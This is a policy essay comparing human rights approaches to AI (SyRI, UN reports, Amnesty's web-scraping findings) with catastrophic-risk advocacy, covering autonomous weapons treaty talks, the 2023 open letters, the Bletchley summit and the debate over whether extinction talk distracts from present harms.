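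The SyRI judgment is an unusual landmark for AI law. The judges accepted, for lack of evidence to the contrary, that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, so it may have been little more than a complicated scoring system. They also did not find that it had wrongly accused anyone. The state lost because it could not show that an opaque and intrusive system had adequate safeguards. Researchers who worry about loss of control would like AI developers to have to show something similar before they release a model.

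But those researchers lack the legal starting point that the Dutch groups had. Under Article 8, linking someone's tax and housing records interferes with their private life, and the state has to justify it even if the person suffers no further harm. A company does not interfere with anyone's private life just by keeping a dangerous model on its own servers.

### What the High Commissioner asked for in 2021

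Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, extended the argument about safeguards from one Dutch law to AI in general. In September 2021 her office published *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age*, a report to the Human Rights Council with examples from policing and border control, public services, employment and the management of online information. She recommended one ban and two moratoriums. The moratoriums differ in scope and in what would end them, though summaries of the report, such as one on the legal news site JD Supra, tend to treat them as one.

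| Measure | What it would cover | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law | No end date |
| Moratorium on sale and use | AI systems that carry a high risk to human rights | When adequate safeguards are in place |
| Moratorium on use in public spaces | Remote biometric recognition, such as cameras that identify faces at a distance | At the earliest, when the authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects |

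The moratoriums Bachelet recommended put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the system, much as the Dutch court had done. They covered the sale and use of AI systems that put rights at high risk, but not AI research or the training of more capable models. Her recommendations did not bind any state.

Bachelet warned that AI could have "negative, even catastrophic, effects", in a statement reproduced in IHRO World's *Artificial intelligence risks to privacy demand urgent action* (2021). The danger she described came from people using AI without enough regard for human rights, rather than from a system escaping its users' control. Her successor did not speak of AI as an existential risk until five years later.

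### Ten rights for generative AI

SyRI and face recognition sort people into categories. Generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, raised questions that the earlier reports had barely touched, such as who owns a style of drawing and what a chatbot may do to a child. The High Commissioner's office already had a project called B-Tech, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In 2023 it issued a *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, which sorts the possible harms under ten headings:

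- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
- privacy
- property
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- taking part in public affairs
- work and earning a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science

Each heading comes with examples. According to a summary published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which monitors companies' conduct, this approach directs attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and gives governments, companies and campaigners agreed norms and a common language. A company that finds a problem under "privacy" can look up what the right requires and what a victim can claim, which it could not do with a heading such as "societal harm".

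Neither extinction nor loss of control has a heading. Yet B-Tech claimed, as quoted by Lazzaro (2024) in *Fortune*, that the most significant harms to people from generative AI "are in fact impacts on internationally agreed human rights". This can be read as including catastrophe, since a pandemic that someone engineered with a chatbot's help would plainly be physical harm and would destroy most of the other rights on the list as well. On that reading the claim is true, but it does not help anyone decide how to divide effort between a pandemic that may never come and fake sexual images that are circulating now.

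Loss of control fits the taxonomy less well. If an AI system took over the running of a country and treated everyone kindly, people would still have lost their say in public affairs, which is on the list. But the taxonomy assumes that a company or state caused the harm and can put it right, and neither would be in charge any more. The taxonomy also leaves out people who might have been born later, because it covers only rights that somebody holds.

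ICAAD (2025), a human rights nonprofit, and the law firm King & Wood Mallesons continued the work of sorting harms by right with their own framework, which also matches ten rights with the harms AI can do. They complain that most lists of AI harms, and most databases of AI incidents, make no explicit link to human rights violations. The complaint fairly describes a gap between two literatures, since a database that records a chatbot's bad advice as a "safety failure" leaves out who had a duty to prevent it.

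### Amnesty's case against web scraping

The boldest use of the rights-based account so far is Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell*, published in May 2026. Amnesty examined the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney, DeepSeek and other popular products, and found that they endanger the rights to privacy, equality, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. It reached this finding by comparing academic studies, press investigations and the companies' own policies with the legal standards.

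The central argument is about privacy. Developers train large models on text and images that software copies from millions of websites, a practice called web scraping. This material includes personal data, usually taken without people's knowledge or consent. The High Commissioner's office has said that publishing something online does not remove its legal protection. Amnesty had already argued that face recognition in public is never proportionate because it collects everyone's data indiscriminately, and it now applies the same reasoning to training data. If this is right, the violation happens when the data is collected, before anyone uses the model.

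Applying the proportionality test to OpenAI is open to challenge, because courts developed the test for the acts of public authorities, not private companies. Amnesty has an answer, since the UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 1988 that the law must also regulate personal information held by private bodies. But this gives states a duty to regulate scraping, and how strictly they must do so is debatable. Amnesty is also inconsistent about how much it has shown. In its summary, it calls the systems "fundamentally incompatible" with human rights law, but in its conclusions it writes that many of their design features "appear incompatible with aspects of" that law.

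On equality, Amnesty points to research showing racial, gender and cultural bias in the models' output, and to the dominance of English in their training data. On expression, it warns that models used to moderate social media may misread other languages and delete legitimate posts. The finding on thought concerns a question that Kaye left open in 2018. Amnesty cites research suggesting that a model's predictive suggestions can change people's views as they write, and concludes that this "may constitute coercion". This matters because freedom of thought is absolute, so a company could not defend itself by pointing to the benefits. The evidence for this finding is the weakest of the four, since a friend's suggestions can also change what somebody writes.

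Amnesty wrote to ten companies, and five had replied by the time it published. OpenAI said it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty had not verified these claims and said they did not affect its findings. Meta cited a lack of time and sent links to its human rights reports.

Amnesty wants states to prohibit standalone generative AI systems that are built on unlawful web scraping or have shown patterns of discrimination. It defines unlawful web scraping as bulk collection without protection against taking personal data from people who have not agreed. "Standalone" excludes products in which generative AI is only an added feature, such as a word processor with a writing assistant. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the privacy argument, because if scraping makes a chatbot unlawful, the same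 model should also be unlawful inside a word processor.

Amnesty points to small language models trained on narrower data in response to the obvious objection that the ban would abolish the technology. It describes these models as more accurate and less wasteful. That may be true within one specialty, but most people who use ChatGPT want a general tool.

If states adopted the ban, it would take some of the world's most capable models off the market. Many catastrophic risk researchers might welcome that, but they would still find the ban poorly targeted. A model trained entirely on licensed virology papers could help someone make a pathogen without raising any privacy problem, and a harmless program for drawing cartoons could be illegal because its developer scraped family photographs.

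### Why this work starts from harm that has happened

The people who built the rights-based account were mostly lawyers and campaigners. Lawyers need a claimant and an act that a court can judge, and campaigners are more effective when they can name and picture someone affected. This helps explain why the best-documented cases concern welfare, policing and borders, where the state keeps files on people and lawyers can ask to see them.

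The rapporteurs' mandates narrowed the focus further. Kaye, Alston and Achiume each covered one theme and examined how AI affected it. This produced detailed findings that a general inquiry into "AI risk" would probably have missed. But no rapporteur was assigned to ask whether people could lose control of AI altogether.

Existing treaties also helped campaigners, who in 2018 only had to persuade governments to apply principles they had signed decades earlier, rather than accept a new one. The drawback is that new problems have to fit old rights. Shany records a worry that lawyers may overload norms created for very different purposes, and that these norms may still miss problems peculiar to AI, such as the opacity of its decisions.

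Human rights law can also address harm before it happens. The Toronto Declaration called for assessments before deployment, the Dutch judges acted without proof that anybody had been falsely accused, and Bachelet wanted whole classes of systems off the market until someone could show they were safe. But each forecast was based on past events, since lawyers could point to earlier systems that had discriminated and to people whose data the authorities had already taken. Human rights courts have little experience weighing the laboratory tests and theory behind fears about loss of control.

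Some campaigners treat the lack of a record of catastrophic AI harm as proof that there is no danger. In 2024 Access Now accused groups close to effective altruism of taking a "radically utilitarian" approach at odds with human rights, and complained that regulators were wasting energy on "science fiction risks that will never materialize". The complaint about wasted energy deserves an answer, because regulators have limited staff and surveillance and online abuse already harm people. But Access Now gives no grounds for saying that the risks will never materialize, and it would be unlikely to accept a similar assurance from a ministry that wanted to use an untested system on benefit claimants.

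## Autonomous weapons, an early cause of both groups

Human rights groups campaigned against fully autonomous weapons before any army was known to have deployed one. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report calling for a ban on weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Less than three years later, researchers who worried about catastrophic risk asked for a very similar ban, for largely different reasons.

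### Dignity and accountability

*Losing Humanity* argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone responsible would make the law a weaker deterrent. In April 2013 a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted a ban before investment and new military doctrine made these weapons impossible to stop.

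That spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the subject to the Human Rights Council in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He defined an autonomous weapon as a robotic weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, a definition that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both accepted. Heyns also counted a weapon as autonomous if a supervisor could override it but it made decisions in nanoseconds, leaving the supervisor no real chance to intervene.

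Heyns took the case for these weapons seriously. Robots do not panic, take revenge or rape. A frightened soldier may shoot at a stranger who might be armed, while a robot could move closer and fire only if someone fired at it. But the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and a robot might be unable to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. The laws also require commanders to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which takes judgement about context. Heyns concluded that robots might meet these rules in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where they only returned fire, and fail in others.

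When a robot kills someone unlawfully, it may be hard to hold anyone accountable. A court cannot punish the robot. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known it was coming, but he may not understand the software well enough to have foreseen what the robot would do. Probably no one who built the robot understands all of it, because so many people worked on it. The victim's family could sue the manufacturer, but they would usually have to do so in a foreign country, and often they could not afford to. Heyns wrote that a weapon should be unlawful if nobody can properly be held responsible for its effects.

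He also suggested remedies: states could assign responsibility before using a robot, or require it to record every killing for later review. This makes accountability a rather weak basis for a permanent ban, because a government could answer the objection by changing its laws and equipment.

The argument from dignity is harder to answer. Heyns asked whether it would be "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. If it is, he wrote, no other consideration can justify using them. The objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians, because it concerns how the decision is made. On this view, a person should have to deliberate before taking a life and bear responsibility for it afterwards. Heyns cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued that the laws of war implicitly require a human to make the decision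 to kill. Every death that a machine decides on would therefore be an arbitrary deprivation of life, which human rights law prohibits.

One objection is that a gunner who shells a distant position doesn't deliberate about each person there either. Heyns's point about landmines is a partial answer. He said states banned them partly because a mine kills without anyone deciding to kill at that moment. But the gunner's case shows that the law already tolerates much killing with little thought for the individual.

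Heyns called for national moratoria on testing, producing and using these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. He did not ask for a permanent ban, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wished to deploy them.

### Arms races and cheap mass killing

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (2015) published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, warning against starting a military AI arms race and calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The signatories included Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, two founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and three of its advisers, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell (CSER, *Researchers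 Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015).

*Scientists warn of impending robot wars* quotes the letter's best-known phrase, that autonomous weapons could become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap and widespread. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a small armed drone doesn't require rare materials or a large organisation. Once a major power mass-produces such drones, others will copy them, and some will reach terrorists and warlords. Autonomy also allows killing on a larger scale because an attacker no longer needs a person to operate each weapon, so someone who could recruit only ten gunmen might be able to launch ten thousand drones.

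Russell and the institute turned this into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in November 2017. It shows swarms of armed micro-drones carrying out assassinations and terrorist attacks, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's own research centre, CHAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) reports that the first film had over 70 million views by the time the sequel came out in 2021.

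The central danger in this argument is a drone swarm that does exactly what a terrorist wants. The argument does not require superintelligence, a machine that escapes human control, or extinction, which puts it at the less speculative end of catastrophic-risk research. It does depend on a forecast that has held up only in part. The letter said in 2015 that such weapons were feasible within years. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that activists said armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in some conflict zones but were not in widespread use.

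### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes

If an army could show that its robots wrongly kill half as many civilians per raid as its soldiers do, that would answer part of the human rights case against them, the doubt about whether robots can obey the laws of war. Heyns noted an argument that states might then have a duty to use the robots, much as some human rights groups had argued that armies with precision bombs should use them instead of cruder ones.

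But a lower error rate per raid does not guarantee fewer deaths. Heyns expected governments to use force more readily when they no longer had to risk their own troops. If soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians per hundred raids and robots would kill five, replacing a hundred human raids with three hundred robot raids raises these deaths from ten to fifteen. This is an argument about consequences, and a catastrophic risk researcher could have made it.

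The dignity argument would hold even if autonomous weapons reduced total deaths. That makes it strong as a principle, but anyone who accepts it has to accept that some civilians may die who would have survived if these weapons had been used. A government would find that hard to explain to their families.

The Future of Life Institute would also object to accurate weapons. A drone that reliably identifies its target is more useful to an assassin, and a weapon that works well gives rival armies more reason to buy it. Evidence could in principle answer most of this objection, if it showed that governments could keep the weapons from people who would misuse them and avoid an arms race, and that fewer people died. The dignity argument is more like the side constraints that Loi and colleagues wanted longtermists to respect.

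The two arguments also give different answers about particular weapons:

| Weapon | Dignity and accountability | Arms races and mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| A system that automatically destroys incoming rockets | Little objection, since it does not select people | Little objection, since the letter opposed offensive weapons |
| A few accurate, costly robots that one army keeps under close guard | Strong objection if they decide whom to kill | Weaker objection, unless rivals start to copy them |
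| Thousands of cheap drones, each waiting for an officer's approval | Largely answered if the officer has time to think | Only partly answered, since a buyer might remove the approval step |

The last row points to a difficulty for any ban, which is that the same machine can be lawful or unlawful depending on its software. Heyns described South Korean guard robots that people operated but that also had an "automatic mode". Verifying that nobody will ever switch on such a mode would be much harder for an inspector than counting missiles.

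### From the Human Rights Council to Geneva's arms talks

States first debated fully autonomous weapons in an international forum on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council. He warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that 117 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed that November to hold an expert meeting the following May.

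The convention was a natural place to discuss autonomous weapons because it restricts particular weapons. In 1995 its members had agreed to ban blinding lasers, one of the precedents that the 2015 letter cited. But they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

Progress was slow, and it was 2023 before the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted these elements in a "rolling text" that it revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

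Supporters also used the General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These votes put pressure on the holdouts but cannot bind them. The Council of Europe's AI treaty did not offer an alternative, because it exempts national defence.

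Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, that same year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the issue, offered a slower plan of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft ready by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, asked the delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

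Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the rights of observers. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Most participating governments thought the existing rules were not designed for automated targeting, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these positions.

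After an all-night session, the delegates reached a compromise shortly before five in the morning on 21 November, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The expert group will "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The delegates kept Schialer's two-year timetable but dropped his commitment to a treaty.

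The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the experts now have to write an instrument, not just its elements. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The critics seem to have the better case, because decisions still require consensus, which lets Russia or the United States block a binding text in 2028 as they did in 2026.

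### Why the two groups could work together

Stop Killer Robots and the Future of Life Institute criticised the Geneva decision in similar terms. The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, complained that states were content to talk for a fourteenth year. They had long been allies. In 2017 the campaign hosted a screening of *Slaughterbots* in Geneva during a meeting of government experts there, Common Dreams (2017) reported. Four years later the Future of Life Institute (2021) backed the Red Cross's call for a treaty, urged its readers to sign an Amnesty International petition, and announced a panel with speakers from both the campaign and the Red Cross.

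It helped that both groups wanted the same remedy, "meaningful human control." Human rights lawyers wanted somebody who could deliberate and later stand trial, while catastrophic risk researchers wanted to limit how many people one attacker could kill. Both could ask for the same treaty without accepting each other's reasons. It also helped that autonomous weapons were a specific technology with a short working definition, whereas "advanced AI" can mean almost anything.

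The two groups also did not have to argue about which harm mattered more. When the campaign began, the victims it warned about were hypothetical, like those in the later film, so neither group could accuse the other of neglecting people who were already suffering. A treaty would not have taken staff or money from the lawyers working on welfare systems and police cameras, either.

The two groups' arguments began to mix. Heyns had already warned of an arms race and of robots falling into the hands of criminals. Asaro's legal argument was about human decisions, but a week after the 2015 letter he published *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which recalled the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

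The alliance may be harder to maintain if the Geneva talks fail again. Supporters could then negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Each country that joined would promise not to let machines decide whom to kill, which would be real progress for those who object to the weapons on grounds of dignity, even if Russia and the United States stayed out. The treaty would do much less to stop an arms race, because it would not bind the countries most likely to take part in one.

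## The open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

The alliance against autonomous weapons did not extend to chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By the end of that month AI researchers were criticizing one another's priorities in the press, and by October human rights groups had joined in.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols requiring systems to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators,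 audits, watermarks, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, signed the letter, as did Elon Musk and several people who had opposed autonomous weapons, including Stuart Russell, Huw Price and Peter Asaro. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute later put the total at 31,810. Some early signatures were false, and Hendrix reported in *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems* that the institute had to remove those of Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

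The letter's signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", though they did not use the word "extinction". They also asked about propaganda and lost jobs, but did not mention discrimination or human rights.

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed 37 of the letter's signatories for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Many had neither expected nor wanted a pause, and many were not mainly worried about extinction. All of them thought companies were releasing poorly understood models too fast, and all worried about jobs. Some brought up the abusive conditions in which people label training data, a complaint more often heard from the letter's critics. Thirty-seven people are too few to represent 30,000 signatories, but the interviews suggest that signing the letter was poor evidence of what a person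 feared.

The Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its proposed pause would not require anyone to withdraw systems already on the market. A welfare office could therefore have kept using a faulty model. The moratoriums that Michelle Bachelet had recommended in 2021 could have stopped that use, but a laboratory could still have trained a dangerous model while they were in force.

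The laboratories did not pause. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people signed the call. When Fortune (2026) reported on another letter about slowing AI, in July 2026, the US government had recently forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks. The government acted under export controls, with few published rules, and stopped the use of the models but not the training of their successors.

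### The reply from the DAIR Institute

The first work cited in the pause letter was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its authors did not welcome the citation. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

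On 31 March Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the harms they had in mind: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few, synthetic media reproducing oppression and polluting public information, and a concentration of power that worsens inequality. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

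The four also attacked the institute's longtermism. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they dismissed both the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse as fantasies. They argued that describing software as a powerful mind leads people to trust its output too much and hides who is responsible for it: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The four were computer scientists and linguists, but human rights lawyers make the same demand for accountability when they look for a duty holder.

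The DAIR authors had found a real weakness in the pause letter. Its signatories wrote about an "out-of-control race" and about giving society time to adapt, as if the race were beyond anyone's control. The DAIR authors called it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments* (2023) points out that they did not oppose a pause as such.

But a company chasing profit can still build something it can't control, so naming the people responsible does not settle whether the danger is real. The charge that the signatories exaggerated what AI could do is also less convincing now. Fortune reported that by July 2026 OpenAI had delayed the full release of a new model because US officials were worried about its capabilities.

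### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

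The signatories of the extinction statement did not ask any particular person or institution to act. That probably explains why Altman, whose name had been forged on the pause letter, was willing to sign this statement. He could call reducing the risk of extinction a priority and still train larger models. Critics had already noticed that some of the people warning about AI were also building it, and the statement gave them a much better example than the pause letter had.

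In its press release, the center said it was "crucial" to address the harm AI was already doing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use. The one-sentence statement that people signed included none of this, and few people who read such a statement go on to read the press release.

Other researchers responded with their own statements. More than 250 members of FAccT, an academic community that studies fairness and accountability in computing, signed one about AI's harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, had signed. Nelson also cited a working group she belonged to, which thought present harms and uncertain future dangers both needed urgent attention.

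Technology experts from Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere were angrier. In a letter published by Free Press, a US media campaign group, they complained that officials ignored them because they talked about "real and present danger and not science fiction", while former technology executives reinvented themselves as activists. Some signatories had gone into exile for criticising repressive governments. The list of signatories in Coding Rights' *Open letter to news media and policy makers* includes one who worked for Access Now.

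### The letter to Rishi Sunak

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited governments and companies to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and experts sent him a letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. The data campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* lists Amnesty International among the signatories.

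The text, quoted by UNI Global Union, describes a "closed-door event" preoccupied with the remote "existential risks" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories wrote that for millions of people, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". They objected to who was invited as well as to the agenda. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the TUC's Kate Bell complained that AI already influenced who got hired and fired, while workers were not represented in the discussions.

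The complaint about representation is different from the complaint about distraction. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone can agree that trade unions should help decide what to do about it, and arguably has more reason to, since everyone's life is at stake. When the summit opened, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 made a more concrete demand. Its *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on Britain to halt and roll back mass surveillance.

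### What the countries agreed at Bletchley

On the summit's first day, the British government published a declaration agreed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China (James and Suleiman, 2023, *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* mentions human rights three times, all near the beginning. The countries welcomed international efforts to protect human rights, hoped that AI would help people to enjoy them, and recognised that their protection needed to be addressed. The last mention is in a long list of issues, including fairness, privacy, bias and safety, all of which the countries called critically important.

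The Bletchley Declaration then said that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, but it did not mention extinction. It named misuse and control problems as possible causes, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

None of this is legally binding. The countries said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The companies themselves had not promised to publish anything.

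The countries still planned more follow-up on catastrophic harm. They resolved to support an international network of research on the safety of frontier models and agreed to meet again in 2024, but planned nothing comparable for human rights. This difference matters less than it may seem, because all of them had already ratified at least some human rights treaties, while no treaty on frontier models existed. The Council of Europe's AI treaty later drew on the declaration.

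The record of the second day supports the complaint about the guest list. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants in a session on testing new models. The list does not include China, trade unions or human rights groups. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) nevertheless describes a "broad and inclusive discussion".

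Later summits moved away from catastrophic risk. In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusiveness to safety as goals, although 16 companies voluntarily promised to manage the risks of frontier models. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A year later, India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which focused on economic development and wider access to the technology.

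### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that by "focusing on hypothetical and long-term risks," the pause letter drew attention away from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. In 2024, several human rights advocates wrote in Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* that the concept of AI safety distracts from how unequally AI affects people.

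Access Now makes the fullest version of this argument. Besides complaining that regulators' energy is being wasted, it argues that groups close to effective altruism draw the public's attention away from real harms, and that this suits an industry that would rather avoid strong regulation. If this is right, talking about extinction does damage even when the speaker is sincere.

Public attention is the easiest part of the charge to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. Most participants were American, and 1,500 in the second experiment were British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation,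 and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's belief in AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower belief in its capacity to cause immediate harm, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

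One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few were likely to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Their conclusion that there was no "consistent evidence" of distraction is more cautious than their paper's title.

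On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI catastrophe, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the finding as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support so strong a claim. Participants saw five headlines once, while the public has seen them for years. More importantly, a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has to divide its limited time between bioweapons and benefit fraud software, and a foundation can't give the same million dollars to work on both.

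An adequate test would compare committee hearings, enforcement staff and grants before and after 2023, and estimate what legislators and donors would otherwise have done. The answer is not obvious for grants, because Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and might well have spent the same money on malaria or pandemics, and none of it on digital rights.

Legislators do not seem to have dropped human rights. The EU adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe adopted its AI treaty within about seven months of Bletchley. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly asked states, in a non-binding resolution, to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, much as Bachelet had recommended. Access Now thinks exemptions ruined both the Act and the treaty, but it blames those exemptions largely on national security and industry lobbying. Ministries had also wanted exemptions for police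 and border guards long before anyone lobbied them about extinction risk.

The later summits also fit poorly with the charge that fear of extinction distracted from human rights. If that fear had kept human rights off the agenda, they should have gained the most when extinction received less attention in Paris, but investment and economic growth seem to have gained more. The best evidence for the charge is still Bletchley, where companies got many of the limited places, but that shows only who attended a two-day summit.

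Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe have a self-interested reason to talk about present harm, although Access Now most wants them to discuss different harms, namely surveillance and discrimination.

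### Comparing the two camps

By the end of 2023, the quarrel had become a subject of study. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) collects the complaints that two camps, which it calls "Ethics" and "Alignment", make about each other. The paper withholds some references to protect individuals, which suggests how bitter the quarrel had become.

People on the ethics side complained that companies had fired some of them for raising problems and then invested heavily in alignment research. They thought alignment researchers had more money and influence but could not explain how AI would kill everyone. They also suspected that rich people worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm that would affect them. Alignment researchers complained that the ethics side ridiculed them as a religion or as racists without explaining why an uncontrollable AI was impossible. They thought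 that if it was possible, working only on bias meant attending to minor problems while ignoring a disaster.

Differences in manners made the divide worse. Alignment researchers went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people there why they dismissed the danger. Such directness might be normal among rationalists, but it felt like an interrogation to others.

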